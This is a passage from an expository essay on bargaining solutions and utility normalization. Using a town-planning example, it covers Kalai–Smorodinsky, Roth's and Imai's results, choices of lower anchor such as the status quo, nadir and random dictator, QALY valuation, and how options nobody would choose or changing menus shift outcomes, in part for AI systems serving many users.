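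The same steps work for any two-person problem if people can throw utility away, since the set then contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The proof uses monotonicity only to restore the missing options, which changes neither person's maximum. It therefore needs only a weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, which applies only when the set grows without changing either coordinate of the ideal point.

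### Three or more people

Roth's 1979 paper *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* showed that the seemingly natural way to extend the rule, giving everyone the same fraction, can go badly wrong. Suppose Dev runs a café beside the vacant site and would be equally happy with a park or a pool. To keep the example simple, we leave out the library and assume that an empty site is worth 0 to everyone.

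| Option | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing built | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dev's utility equals Ana's plus Ben's in every row and every lottery. The three utilities can be equal only if they are all 0, so a rule that requires equal fractions leaves the site empty. A coin toss between the park and the pool would be better for everyone.

Roth also proved that no other rule for three or more people combines Pareto efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. In the table, any efficient choice gives Dev 1, because he is fully satisfied whenever the town builds something. Suppose the town could also build a large leisure complex that gives Ana and Ben 1 each but takes the café's land and leaves Dev with 0. The three residents' positions are then interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each must get 2/3, which they do if the town draws one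 of the three projects at random. Nobody's maximum has changed, so by restricted monotonicity Dev shouldn't lose anything, but he falls from 1 to 2/3. The argument doesn't use scale invariance, so giving up that axiom wouldn't remove the conflict.

One repair is to maximize the smallest fraction instead of requiring equality. In the three-row table, the solution under this maximin version is the coin toss, which gives Ana and Ben 1/2 each and Dev 1. But this version can still allow waste. If the town could also shut Dev's café half the time for no reason, doing so would lower his fraction to 1/2 but leave the smallest fraction unchanged, so the coin toss would be a maximin solution with or without the closures.

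The leximin version breaks such ties. It maximizes the smallest fraction, then the second smallest among the outcomes that remain, and so on, so Dev keeps his café open. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proved that this is the only rule with five properties: efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, and weakened forms of independence and monotonicity. The weakened independence axiom applies only when the ideal point stays the same. The weakened monotonicity axiom ensures that a person doesn't lose when the feasible set grows, but only if the combinations of utilities available to everybody else stay the same.

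The leisure complex doesn't meet that last condition, because it lets Ana and Ben both have 1 for the first time. So the leximin version is allowed to cut Dev's share when the complex becomes possible, and it does. Imai's theorem gives up the guarantee that new opportunities never hurt anyone, which was part of monotonicity's appeal. Roth's proof shows that any efficient and symmetric rule must make some such concession.

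### Equal fractions or the greatest sum

In the two-person town, summing and equalizing give similar totals on the 0-to-1 scale, 1.2 for the library and 1.17 for the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery. But the two approaches can distribute the total very differently. Suppose one option gives the first person 1 and the second 0, another does the reverse, and a third gives the first person 1 and the second 0.02. Summing on this scale, the rule that Dhillon and Mertens axiomatized, picks the third option, with a total of 1.02. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people about 0.505, for a total of 1.01. Summing thus takes away almost half of the second person's possible gain to raise the total by 0.01. Steinerberger describes cases of this kind and compares the first person to a utility monster. Range normalization has already removed any difference in intensity here, so rescaling alone doesn't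 prevent very unequal results.

Equalizing can also lower the sum of utilities. With two people on 0-to-1 scales, a short calculation shows that the loss is never more than a ninth of the greatest possible sum. With many people it can be far larger, because the maximin and leximin versions ignore how many people are on each side. When Cleo, who has the same scores as Ana, moved to the town, relative utilitarianism switched from the library to the park. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery would stay the same, even if a thousand people with Ana's tastes moved in. People who think the number on each side should matter will find this hard to accept.

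In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) measure how much money is lost by requiring that a seller and a buyer expect equal fractions of their best possible gains. Each side knows privately what the good is worth to them, and the trading rule must be truthful, meaning that it gives neither a reason to lie. Suppose the good is worth nothing to the seller and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller's best price is 0.5, with an expected gain of 0.25, and the buyer's is 0, with an expected gain of 0.5. At a price of 0.2, the seller expects 0.16 and the buyer 0.32, which is 64% of the best possible for each. Their combined gain is 96% of the maximum. In every market, some truthful rule with equal expected fractions achieves at least half of the greatest total gain that truthful rules can reach,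 and no higher share can be guaranteed. Requiring equal amounts of money instead can lose much more, and in some markets it wipes out nearly all the gains from trade.

Equal fractions of utility can also be unequal shares of what people are bargaining over. Kıbrıs imagines a country negotiating with the European Union over its tariff on imports from the Union, a number *t* between 0 and 1. If the Union's utility is 1 − *t*, the country's is *t* and both get 0 without a deal, then Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both set *t* at 0.5. If the country is more averse to risk and its utility is the square root of *t*, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash's rule and 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The country gets worse terms because it is more averse to risk, and this outcome is hard to defend as fair if its need for the revenue is the same.

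Using lotteries conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. Under the town's solution, a 5/6 chance of the library and a 1/6 chance of the pool is better than either building for certain. An observer who obeys the expected utility axioms can never rank a lottery above all of its prizes. A supporter of equal fractions must therefore reject those axioms for social choices, perhaps by arguing that it is fair to give Ben some chance of getting his pool. This argument is plausible before the draw but weaker afterwards. If the pool wins the draw, Ana gets her worst project, and she can point out that the library would split the benefits far more evenly.

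### Evidence from experiments

There is little direct evidence that people choose equal fractions when they bargain. Steinerberger cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as some evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But the experiment appears to have compared Nash's rule with a different rule, Kalai's proportional solution, which fixes the ratio between two people's gains regardless of their maxima. If so, it supports the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only indirectly. Roth mentions that H. W. Crott proposed the solution in 1971, based on some experimental results, four years before Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms.

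A sharper test would add an option that raises one bargainer's maximum but that Nash's rule wouldn't pick, and change nothing else. Her share should then rise if people aim for equal fractions of their maximum gains, but not if they follow Nash's rule or the proportional solution.

### Prediction for several groups

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when one model must make predictions for several groups of people and adjusting it to help one group hurts another. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the groups as bargainers. A group's utility is the negative of its average prediction error. Its lower anchor is its error under a simple baseline, such as predicting the same value for everyone, and its ideal is the lowest error that any allowed model achieves for that group alone. They choose the model that maximizes the smallest fraction of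 possible improvement achieved by any group. No lottery is needed if the error is a convex function of the prediction, as squared error is, and every average of allowed models is also allowed, because averaging two models' predictions is then at least as good for every group as tossing a coin between the models.

Han and colleagues test the method on the 2018 American Community Survey. Their main example uses linear models to predict the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes in North Dakota from age alone, for white and non-white workers. Age predicts income far better for non-white workers, whose possible improvement over the baseline is about ten times as large. Minimax regret, an existing method, minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error it could have. It gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than the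 baseline would, at −74%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky method gives both groups 57%.

The difference comes from the units. The two groups' ranges differ by a factor of ten, so a shortfall of 18% for non-white workers is about as large in raw error as one of 174% for white workers, and minimax regret treats the two as equal.

The method is designed to produce equal percentages, so the −74% is more informative. It is an example of how much harm an unscaled comparison can do, but it comes from an extreme case. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, and chose North Dakota as one of three states to discuss in detail because the imbalance there is strong. Across all 400 combinations, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of cases, and the two were roughly equal in 27%. Han and colleagues describe no separate test data, so the percentages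 measure how well the models fit the survey rather than how well they would predict new workers' incomes.

The method guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the allowed models. Choosing the baseline would give every group an improvement of 0, so the largest achievable minimum improvement can't be negative.

In practice, the errors must be estimated from a sample. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the smallest fraction achieved by the learned model falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times *r*/Δ, where *r* bounds the gap between measured and true error for all groups and all allowed models at once, and Δ is the smallest of the groups' maximum possible improvements. The theorem requires a positive Δ and samples large enough that *r* is less than a quarter of Δ. If the loss function is well behaved and the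 class of models is not too complex, *r* shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smallest group's sample size, so four times as much data halves the bound.

The guarantee has Δ in the denominator, so it is weakest when some group has little to gain from any model. Dividing by a small range magnifies every error in measuring it. The guarantee also doesn't cover heavily overparameterized models, such as many large neural networks, because the bound on *r* fails for model classes that flexible.

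## Choosing the lower anchor

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for the town measured each resident's gains from (0, 0), but Ana can name a starting point that suits her better. Raising one person's lower anchor moves the choice in that person's favour, whether we add utilities or equalize the fraction of the possible gain each person gets. In a sum, a higher anchor shortens the distance to Ana's maximum, so each unit of her utility gets more weight. With equal fractions, any given project takes her a smaller part of the way from her anchor to her maximum, so she needs a better outcome to reach the same fraction as everyone else.

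The table shows the positions of several lower anchors in the town and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for each. We leave out the toxic dump for now and keep the maxima at 10 for Ana and 100 for Ben.

| Lower anchor | Ana | Ben | Choice | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible outcome | 0 | 0 | Library 5/6, pool 1/6 | 5.8 | 58.3 |
| Status quo (empty site) | 4 | 0 | Library for certain | 7.0 | 50.0 |
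| Nadir point | 0 | 0 | Library 5/6, pool 1/6 | 5.8 | 58.3 |
| Average of the four options | 5.25 | 37.5 | Library 93%, pool 7% | 6.5 | 53.7 |
| A randomly chosen resident decides | 5 | 50 | Library 5/6, pool 1/6 | 5.8 | 58.3 |

### The worst outcome and threats

An arbitrator can anchor a person's scale at the worst feasible outcome if she knows the options and that person's utilities. She needn't know who owns what, what happened before or what anyone else wants. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018) compared this rule with four others and found that it had the best formal properties. He still doubted that the worst case should matter, because it seems to invite extortion.

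Suppose a waste company offers Ben the right to turn the site into a dump. Ben is indifferent between a dump and an empty site. Because the dump is now feasible, Ana's lower anchor falls from 0 to −90, and even the pool takes her 90% of the way from there to her maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore raises the pool's chance from 17% to 82%. Ana's expected utility drops from 5.8 to 1.2, which is less than she would get if the town built nothing. This happens even if Ben never threatens to build the dump, and whether or not Ana would believe such a threat.

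A reader of Armstrong's post objected that the rule lets wildly hypothetical outcomes decide what we do. Armstrong answered that the minimum is the lowest expected utility of any policy, not the worst thing that could conceivably happen, so a disaster has little effect if no policy makes it likely. This answer is weaker for a powerful AI system, which could make many disasters likely if it tried. The worst policy for Ana would be one in which the system does its best to harm her, so the more harm it could do her, the less weight she would get when it serves her.

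### The status quo

Compared with the empty site, Ana could gain up to 6, and the library gives her 3. Ben could gain up to 100, and the library gives him 50. Each gets half of their possible gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is to choose the library with certainty. If we add the two fractions instead, the library and the park tie at 1.0, and the pool gets 0.33.

This calculation keeps Ben's maximum at 100, although the pool would leave Ana worse off than an empty site. If we exclude such outcomes, as bargaining theorists usually do, Ben's maximum is 71.4, which he gets from a lottery between the library and the pool that leaves Ana at exactly 4. With that maximum, the solution gives the library a 5/6 chance and the park a 1/6 chance, which is even better for Ana.

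The status quo is usually easy to observe, and a rule that starts from it can guarantee that nobody will expect to end up worse off than now. It also stays the same when someone thinks of a terrible new use for the site. Its main fault is that it protects whatever advantages people already have. Suppose Ana starts walking her dog on the empty site, which is now worth 8 to her. With the maxima at 10 and 100, the solution becomes a coin toss between the park and the library, and Ben's expected utility falls from 50 to 25, although neither his wishes nor the three projects have changed. If the park already existed, Ana would have nothing to gain from any change, and the town could never replace the park without breaking the guarantee.

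Whether this is unfair depends on how Ana got the advantage. If she had bought the site, most people would think she was entitled to start from what she had. It is harder to justify giving her more just because she used it first. The anchor also gives Ben a reason to spoil the site before the talks begin. Tipping rubble on it would lower Ana's anchor and improve his terms.

### Disagreement when nobody bargains

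For actual bargaining, theorists usually use the disagreement point, which can differ from the status quo. If the council will sell the site to a developer unless the residents agree by June, the anchor is the utility each of them would get from the sale. The practical reason for this choice is that nobody willingly signs a deal that is worse for her than no deal. But an arbitrator has to predict what would happen if the talks failed, and the parties can influence that. In Nash's 1953 model, each side first commits to a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. If Ben can bind himself to open the dump after a failed negotiation, Ana's anchor falls to −90 again. He needs a way to commit himself, though, whereas a worst-outcome anchor only requires that the dump be possible.

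Another candidate is the most a person can guarantee herself whatever the others do. If both residents can veto building and nobody can open a dump alone, each can guarantee an empty site, so the anchor is (4, 0). If the council decides without them, Ana can guarantee only her worst outcome. To calculate the guarantee, we have to know what everyone can do and assume the others would hurt her however much they hurt themselves by doing so. This anchor therefore favours people with strong legal rights or enough resources to manage alone.

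What "no agreement" means is less clear for people who all use one AI system, because they don't negotiate with each other and there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where the bargainers are moral theories and the person making the decision is unsure which theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the bargaining as a metaphor and look for whichever disagreement point makes the method give satisfactory answers. If the anchor for an AI system is chosen the same way, it is a design decision, and whoever makes it partly decides which users get their way.

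The lower anchor could be the outcome in which the system does nothing. Suppose one user relies on the system to organize her medical care and another uses it to choose films. Switching it off would hurt the first user far more, so her anchor is lower, her range is wider and her wishes count for less, even about matters unrelated to her health. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position. A deal between real bargainers has to reflect this strength, or the stronger side may reject it. A shared AI system has no such reason to favour the people who need it least, unless its operator fears they will leave.

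"No agreement" could also mean that each user gets an equal share of the system's computing time and uses it as she likes. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version of moral bargaining that starts from a similar division, in which each theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in it. A critic can object that the method was supposed to settle how resources are divided. Equal shares seem a reasonable starting point when users want separate things, such as help with their own work. They are less useful when one decision affects everybody, such as which requests the system should refuse, because users can't divide that decision and each control a separate part.

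### The nadir point

The nadir point lists each person's lowest utility among Pareto-efficient outcomes only. In the town, both utilities are 0, Ana's from the pool and Ben's from the park. The dump is excluded because the park is better for Ana and no worse for Ben.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a case about charity to explain why such options shouldn't matter. Abdullah has to choose between four grant applications. He is unsure whether only humans count morally or all sentient animals do, and the two theories value the applications as follows:

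| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is worse than the cash on both theories, so it seems clear that it shouldn't affect Abdullah's choice among the other three options. It does affect his choice if he gives the theories equal weight and adds their range-normalized scores. Without the rat experiment, disease eradication wins with 1.4, against 1.0 for each of the others. With it, the range of the theory that counts all animals grows from 10 to 70, and cash beats disease eradication by 1.86 to 1.83. Nash's rule also switches from disease eradication to cash if its disagreement point combines each theory's worst outcomes. Both rules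 select disease eradication in either case if Abdullah uses the nadir point, which is 10 for one theory and 0 for the other with or without the rat experiment.

To find the nadir point, an arbitrator has to know everyone's preferences and which outcomes are efficient, and with three or more people the point can be hard to compute. The anchor also excludes only threats that benefit nobody. If the waste company pays Ben enough to make the dump worth 101 to him, the dump becomes efficient and Ana's anchor falls to −90. A new resident who loved dumps would have the same effect. So the nadir point favours people who hate things their neighbours don't strongly want.

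### A random policy or a random person

A lower anchor can also be an average over many policies. Of the five rules he compared, Armstrong found mean-max normalization the most appealing. If μ is the mean of a person's utility *u* over the available policies, a policy π gets the score

(*u*(π) − μ) / (max *u* − μ).

A policy chosen at random scores 0 on average and the best policy scores 1. Armstrong reasons that an agent with a single utility function has the job of moving the world from a random outcome to the best one. The difference in utility between the best policy and the random average is also what an agent that didn't know its own goals would gain by learning them, since it could then stop choosing at random.

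If we treat the four options as equally likely, the means are 5.25 for Ana and 37.5 for Ben. The library wins with 0.57, ahead of the park with 0.40 and the pool with −0.11. The rule favours people who like most of the options, because their average is close to their maximum. Adding the dump to the list lowers Ana's mean to −13.8 and Ben's to 30, and the pool then beats the library by 1.58 to 1.16.

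A random policy is also hard to define. If an AI system acts by writing text and we pick the characters at random, it will almost always produce gibberish, so the anchor will be close to doing nothing. If we instead pick at random from the outcomes it could achieve, the anchor will be very different and will depend on how we divide those outcomes into options.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong proposed choosing a person at random instead. Let π*ᵢ be the policy that is best for person *i*. The random-dictator policy, π_rd, picks one of the *n* people with equal probability and follows that person's best policy. Each utility function *Uᵢ* then becomes

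*Ûᵢ* = *Uᵢ* / (E[*Uᵢ* | π*ᵢ*] − E[*Uᵢ* | π_rd]),

where E[*Uᵢ* | π] is the expected utility for person *i* if the agent follows policy π. The agent maximizes the average of the rescaled functions.

In the town, Ana would pick the park and Ben the pool, so an imaginary random draw between the two gives Ana 5 and Ben 50 on average. The denominators are 10 − 5 = 5 for Ana and 100 − 50 = 50 for Ben. The rescaled utilities add up to 2.4 for the library, 2.0 for the park, 2.0 for the pool and 0.8 for an empty site. The library wins even though neither resident would pick it, because the draw only sets the units.

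Adding the dump changes none of these numbers. Neither resident would choose it, so the denominators stay at 5 and 50. The dump scores −18, and the library still has the highest score, 2.4. To apply the rule, we need to know each person's best policy and everybody's expected utility under it, but we don't have to list or count the other policies.

The formula fails for anyone who would be fully satisfied with every other person's choice. Dev, the café owner, is equally happy with the park and the pool. The random draw gives him his maximum whichever of the two he would pick himself, so his denominator is zero. Armstrong accepts that the agent must then choose from the policies that are best for Dev, using the other people's utilities to decide between them. But suppose the library is worth 0.99 to Dev on a scale where the park and the pool are worth 1. The agent would have to reject the library,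 the only good compromise between Ana and Ben, to spare Dev a loss of 0.01. Ties cause another problem, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention when they consider the same anchor. Ana's anchor depends on whether Dev would pick the park or the pool, but his preferences don't determine which he would pick.

Armstrong worried more about double counting. Suppose an agent gives probability *p* to Ana's utility function and 1 − *p* to Ben's, and uses the same probabilities in the draw. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the draw gives Ana *p* and Ben 1 − *p*, so their denominators are 1 − *p* and *p*. The agent then multiplies Ana's rescaled utility by *p* and Ben's by 1 − *p*, so their final weights are *p*/(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is 0.9, these are 9 and 1/9, so Ana counts 81 times as much as Ben although her function was only nine times as likely.

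Large groups of like-minded people get the same double advantage. Suppose Cleo, who shares Ana's tastes over the feasible options, lives in the town again, and the architects improve the library until it is worth 8.5 to both women. With range normalization, the library beats the park 2.2 to 2.0. The random-dictator rule gives each woman a weight of 3 and Ben a weight of 1.5, so the park wins 6.0 to 5.85. Armstrong considered fixes such as replacing *p* with its square root, but found that they all made the result change abruptly when probabilities or preferences changed slightly. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

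A reader pointed out that if people could name the policy they would follow as dictator, they might name a spiteful one. Ben could claim that he would build the dump. The draw would then give Ana −40 on average, which raises her denominator from 5 to 50, while his rises only from 50 to 100. The pool now wins with 1.0, against 0.64 for the library. An agent that worked out each person's best policy from their preferences wouldn't rely on Ben's claim, but he could still try to mislead it about his preferences.

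### Death as zero

Health economists use a fixed outcome, death, as the lower anchor. Health services in England and many other countries compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are the time people spend in a state of health multiplied by the value of that state. Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes states by five aspects of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its older version has three levels for each aspect, which makes 243 states.

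To value these states, researchers ask members of the public how much time they would trade for better health. Someone who is indifferent between ten years in a state and six years in full health gives that state a value of 0.6. Researchers then usually average the answers.

Some respondents would rather die at once than live in the worst states. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, interviewers offered them a choice between immediate death and a ten-year life that begins with 10 − *x* years in the bad state and ends with *x* years in full health. If a respondent is indifferent, the state's value *v* satisfies (10 − *x*)*v* + *x* = 0, so *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*). Respondents answered in steps of three months, so the lowest possible value was −39, for someone who would need nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the state. If 99 people value a state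 at 0.5 and one person values it at −39, the average is about 0.1.

To limit this effect, researchers rescale or cap the negative values. The Canadian study replaced *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*), which simplifies to −*x*/10 and turns −39 into −0.975. A British study of leukaemia, *Population preference values for health states*, instead replaced every value below −1 with −1. Someone who is indifferent when *x* is 5 gets −0.5 under the Canadian method and −1 under the British one. In a newer interview method, the longer life begins with ten years of full health, so no answer can be lower than −1. But *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", since some respondents might have given up more years if more had been available. Schneider (2022), in *The QALY is ableist*, calls the usual limit of −1 rather arbitrary.

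When we added utilities over a fixed list of options, moving someone's zero didn't change the ranking, but here it does, because QALYs multiply a state's value by time. If the value is negative, keeping a person alive in that state lowers the total. According to *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, the British values from the 1990s run from 1 down to −0.594, and about a third of the states have negative values.

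The anchor also affects how much each respondent influences the average. In *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities* (2019), Schneider and van Hout argue that it gives too much influence to people who would readily trade years of life for better health. In their example, one person values immobility at 0.9, pain at 0.8 and both together at 0.7. Another values them at 0.33, 0.66 and 0. The average is about 0.62 for immobility and 0.73 for pain, so the group seems to prefer pain to immobility. But if we put each person's values on a scale from their own worst state (0) to full health (1), the two have equal and opposite preferences. Schneider and van Hout therefore average these range-normalized values and then rescale the result to the average of the original ranges, which gives both states about 0.68.

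One objection is that people who would give up more years of life for better health care more about their health, so their views should count for more. Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, answers with the case of a single parent who refuses to give up any time with her children but would spend all her income on better health. Her range is narrow, but she isn't indifferent to pain. This is a good reason to doubt that the range measures how much someone cares about health, but it doesn't establish that everyone cares equally. Schneider's alternative treats the step from the worst state to full health as equally important for everyone, while the usual scale does the same for a year of healthy life, and both choices are judgments about fairness.

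In practice, the choice seems to matter less than the two-person example suggests. Schneider first simulated 10,000 people, 45% of whom preferred mental to physical health problems and had wider ranges than the rest. The usual average matched this minority's preference, at 0.28 for mental and 0.26 for physical problems. Normalizing reversed the order, to 0.24 and 0.30. He then applied both methods to the answers of 2,985 people in a 1993 British survey, whose ranges varied from 0.01 to 1.98. There, normalizing changed the values of the 243 health states by only 0.022 on average and 0.036 at most. It changed the rank of 156 states, but none moved more than six places. He found no clear tendency for people with wider ranges to have more influence.

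This is partly because wide ranges change the order of states only if the people who have them also dread different states from everyone else. Schneider built this link into his simulation, but it may be weak in the British population. The survey values also lay between −1 and 1 already, so none was as extreme as the −39 that the raw Canadian scale allows. And the data were noisy, since 26% of respondents gave their lowest value to a state other than the one that is worst in every respect.

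Extreme answers can have a larger effect on the value of a single state. In *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, Schneider (2021) examines how 735 people in the same survey valued living in extreme pain with no other health problems. The mean value is 0.24 and the median is 0.43, and 58% of respondents would have preferred a value above the mean. Medians reduce the influence of extreme answers, but they can contradict the majority. In one of Schneider's examples, two out of three people prefer one of two states, but the other has the higher median.

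One advantage of death over the worst state as a lower anchor is that researchers can add an even worse state to the questionnaire without necessarily changing a respondent's values for the existing states. With Schneider's method, the new state would widen people's ranges by different amounts and could change the values of all the other states.

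## How options nobody would choose change the result

A new worst state widens people's ranges in a health survey, and the toxic dump does the same to Ana's range in the town. Once the dump is on the list, her utilities run from −90 to 10 instead of from 0 to 10. Ben is indifferent between the dump and an empty site, so his range stays at 100. The range-normalized scores become:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum without X |
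|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Library | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.2 |
| Pool | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.0 |
| Nothing built | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| X (toxic dump) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The choice moves from the library to the pool, although nobody wants the dump. Ana still prefers the library to the pool by 7 units, but those units now add only 0.07 to the library's lead instead of 0.7. Her weight has fallen to a tenth of what it was and now equals Ben's, so the result is the same as if we had simply added the original numbers. (Variance normalization also switches from the library to the pool if all the options count equally.)

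A much milder option, such as a car park worth −5 to Ana and 0 to Ben, would also change the result, because the pool overtakes the library once Ana's range exceeds 14.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also moved towards the pool when the dump lowered Ana's worst-outcome anchor. Its lottery, with an 82% chance of the pool, nominally gives each resident 91% of their possible gain, up from 58%. But Ana's expected utility is only 1.2, because nearly all of her 91% comes from avoiding a dump that nobody was going to build.

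### Arrow's independence condition

The independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem, seems to forbid this. Peitler and Schlag distinguish it from menu independence, which Arrow assumed without listing it as an axiom. The first requires that society's choice from a menu not depend on people's preferences about options outside the menu. The second requires that removing an option from the menu not change how society ranks the others.

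Relative utilitarianism violates either menu independence or independence, depending on which options we use to measure the ranges. If we use only the feasible options, it violates menu independence, because the library and the pool swap places in the ranking when the dump becomes feasible. If we use all possible options, the ranking stays the same whether or not the town could run a dump. But Ana's horror of dumps then affects the choice between a library and a pool even when a dump isn't feasible, which violates independence.

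Peitler and Schlag argue that both conditions are too strict. Against independence, they use an example by Pearce about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer *x* to *y* because they get 1,001 toys each under *x* and 1,000 under *y*. The fifth prefers *y* because he or she has an illness that is fatal under *x* and cured under *y*. If we measure each child's range over these two options, *x* wins by 4 to 1. Now we add four options that nobody can carry out. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Measured over all six options, one toy hardly matters to the first four children, and *y* wins by almost 5 to 4.

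The extra options affect the four children as the dump affects Ana. They widen each child's range and so shrink everything else on it, but here the result is clearly right. One difference is that the list contains a comparable disaster for every child, while the dump is a disaster only for Ana. If we add a rifle range behind Ben's house, worth −900 to him and 0 to Ana, his weight also falls to a tenth and the library wins again, by 1.92 to 1.90. So the problem may be the lack of an equally bad option for Ben more than the inclusion of the dump. But this defence only works if we can already tell when two disasters are comparable, and the scale was supposed to let us make that comparison.

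On menu independence, Peitler and Schlag cite an example by Sen. Someone may politely leave the last apple in a fruit basket but take it if there is another beside it. The example shows that the menu can matter, but it gives little support to counting the dump. A second apple changes what it means to take the first, while the option of a dump doesn't change the library.

Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker independence condition, which requires only that redundant options not affect the result. The dump isn't redundant, because no lottery over the other options is as bad for Ana.

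Peitler and Schlag disregard more options than this. They call an option comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others, and the lottery can differ from person to person. In the town, the library is comparable to the park and the pool, since Ana would accept a 70% chance of the park in its place and Ben would accept a coin toss. An option can still affect the ranking of the others only if someone finds it better than all of them or worse than all of them, as happens with the dump. Weakening menu independence in this way leads to their rule for feasible options, and weakening Arrow's independence condition leads to their rule for all possible ones. These axioms don't justify excluding the dump, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs a separate reason.

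Full independence can't be such a reason. Armstrong noted in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any normalization that satisfies full independence either lets one utility function dictate the choice or sometimes picks an inefficient option.

### A new scale for every menu

The same difficulty arises for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that she weight each theory's verdicts by the probability that the theory is correct. To make the verdicts comparable, he suggested the principle of equity among moral theories, which says she should treat each theory's best available action as equally right and each theory's worst as equally wrong. If a theory ranks all the actions equally, they all count as maximally right. This is range normalization with theories in place of people, and the scale depends on which actions are available. Lockhart compared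 the principle to an election that counts all votes equally however strongly the voters feel, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

In 2013, Andrew Sepielli criticized the principle as arbitrary, since we could just as well equalize the distance between each theory's best and average option. He also objected that it cannot represent one theory as having more at stake in a decision than another. A white lie might be trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian, but the principle gives both theories the same range. Likewise, if the town council has to choose the colour of a bench, Ana's faint preference for green counts as much as Ben's passionate one for red.

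Another objection is that the exchange rate between two theories can change from one decision to the next. Tarsney notes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that the principle can therefore require someone to knowingly follow a course of action that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory she takes seriously.

This can happen to people too. Suppose the town has a second site, where a dump is impossible. The options there are a park (worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben), a pool (0 and 100), a garden (9 and 40) and a gym (3 and 95). Each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the two sites. Relative utilitarianism picks the pool at the first site, where the dump is an option, and the garden at the second, where the garden scores 1.3 and the gym 1.25. Ana ends up with 9 and Ben with 140. Both would have been better off with the library at the first site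 and the gym at the second, which would have given Ana 10 and Ben 145. Choosing the pool over the library gave Ben 50 more units and Ana 7 fewer, while choosing the garden over the gym gave Ana 6 more and Ben 55 fewer.

Changing the scale with the menu can also make choices run in circles. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* contains a proof that uses three moral theories with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The same numbers work for a council of ten members in groups of four, three and three, with these utilities:

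| Option | Group of four | One group of three | Other group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the menu contains only two options, each member's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the option with more supporters wins. B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four, which makes a cycle. Every normalization based only on the current menu has this problem, whether it uses the range, the variance or something else, because with two options the normalized scores depend only on which one each member prefers.

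If all three options are available, C wins with 5.5, ahead of B with 5 and A with 4.5. But if B drops out, A beats C, even though the council would not have chosen B.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively accept such results. They use a common scale to reach a decision when there is no fact about how theories compare, so they don't think it has to represent differences in stakes or stay the same from one menu to the next. They cite Arif Ahmed's argument that preferences that are circular only across menus avoid a common objection to circular preferences, which is that someone who has them could be led to pay for a series of swaps that leaves her worse off than when she began. They also point out that this kind of inconsistency encourages strategic voting, which is a problem for people but not for theories, since theories don't misreport their rankings.

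Their defence is weaker for the town because Ana and Ben can lie. Also, even if there is no fact about how Ana's and Ben's utilities compare, both would rather have had the library and the gym.

### Fixed and averaged menus

The circles disappear if we use one scale for every decision. Following Sen, philosophers call a normalization narrow if it uses only the current menu and broad if it uses a larger set of options. With fixed positive weights, the town could no longer make a pair of choices that leaves both residents worse off than another pair would. A bench could also count for less than a park.

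Sepielli suggested, without endorsing it, a broad version of Lockhart's principle that treats the best conceivable option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. Under this version the dump would always affect the result, because a dump is always conceivable. It also brings back Cleo's butterfly, the hopeless wish that lost her the park. And it gives no answer for a theory on which there is always something better or worse, as Sepielli acknowledged.

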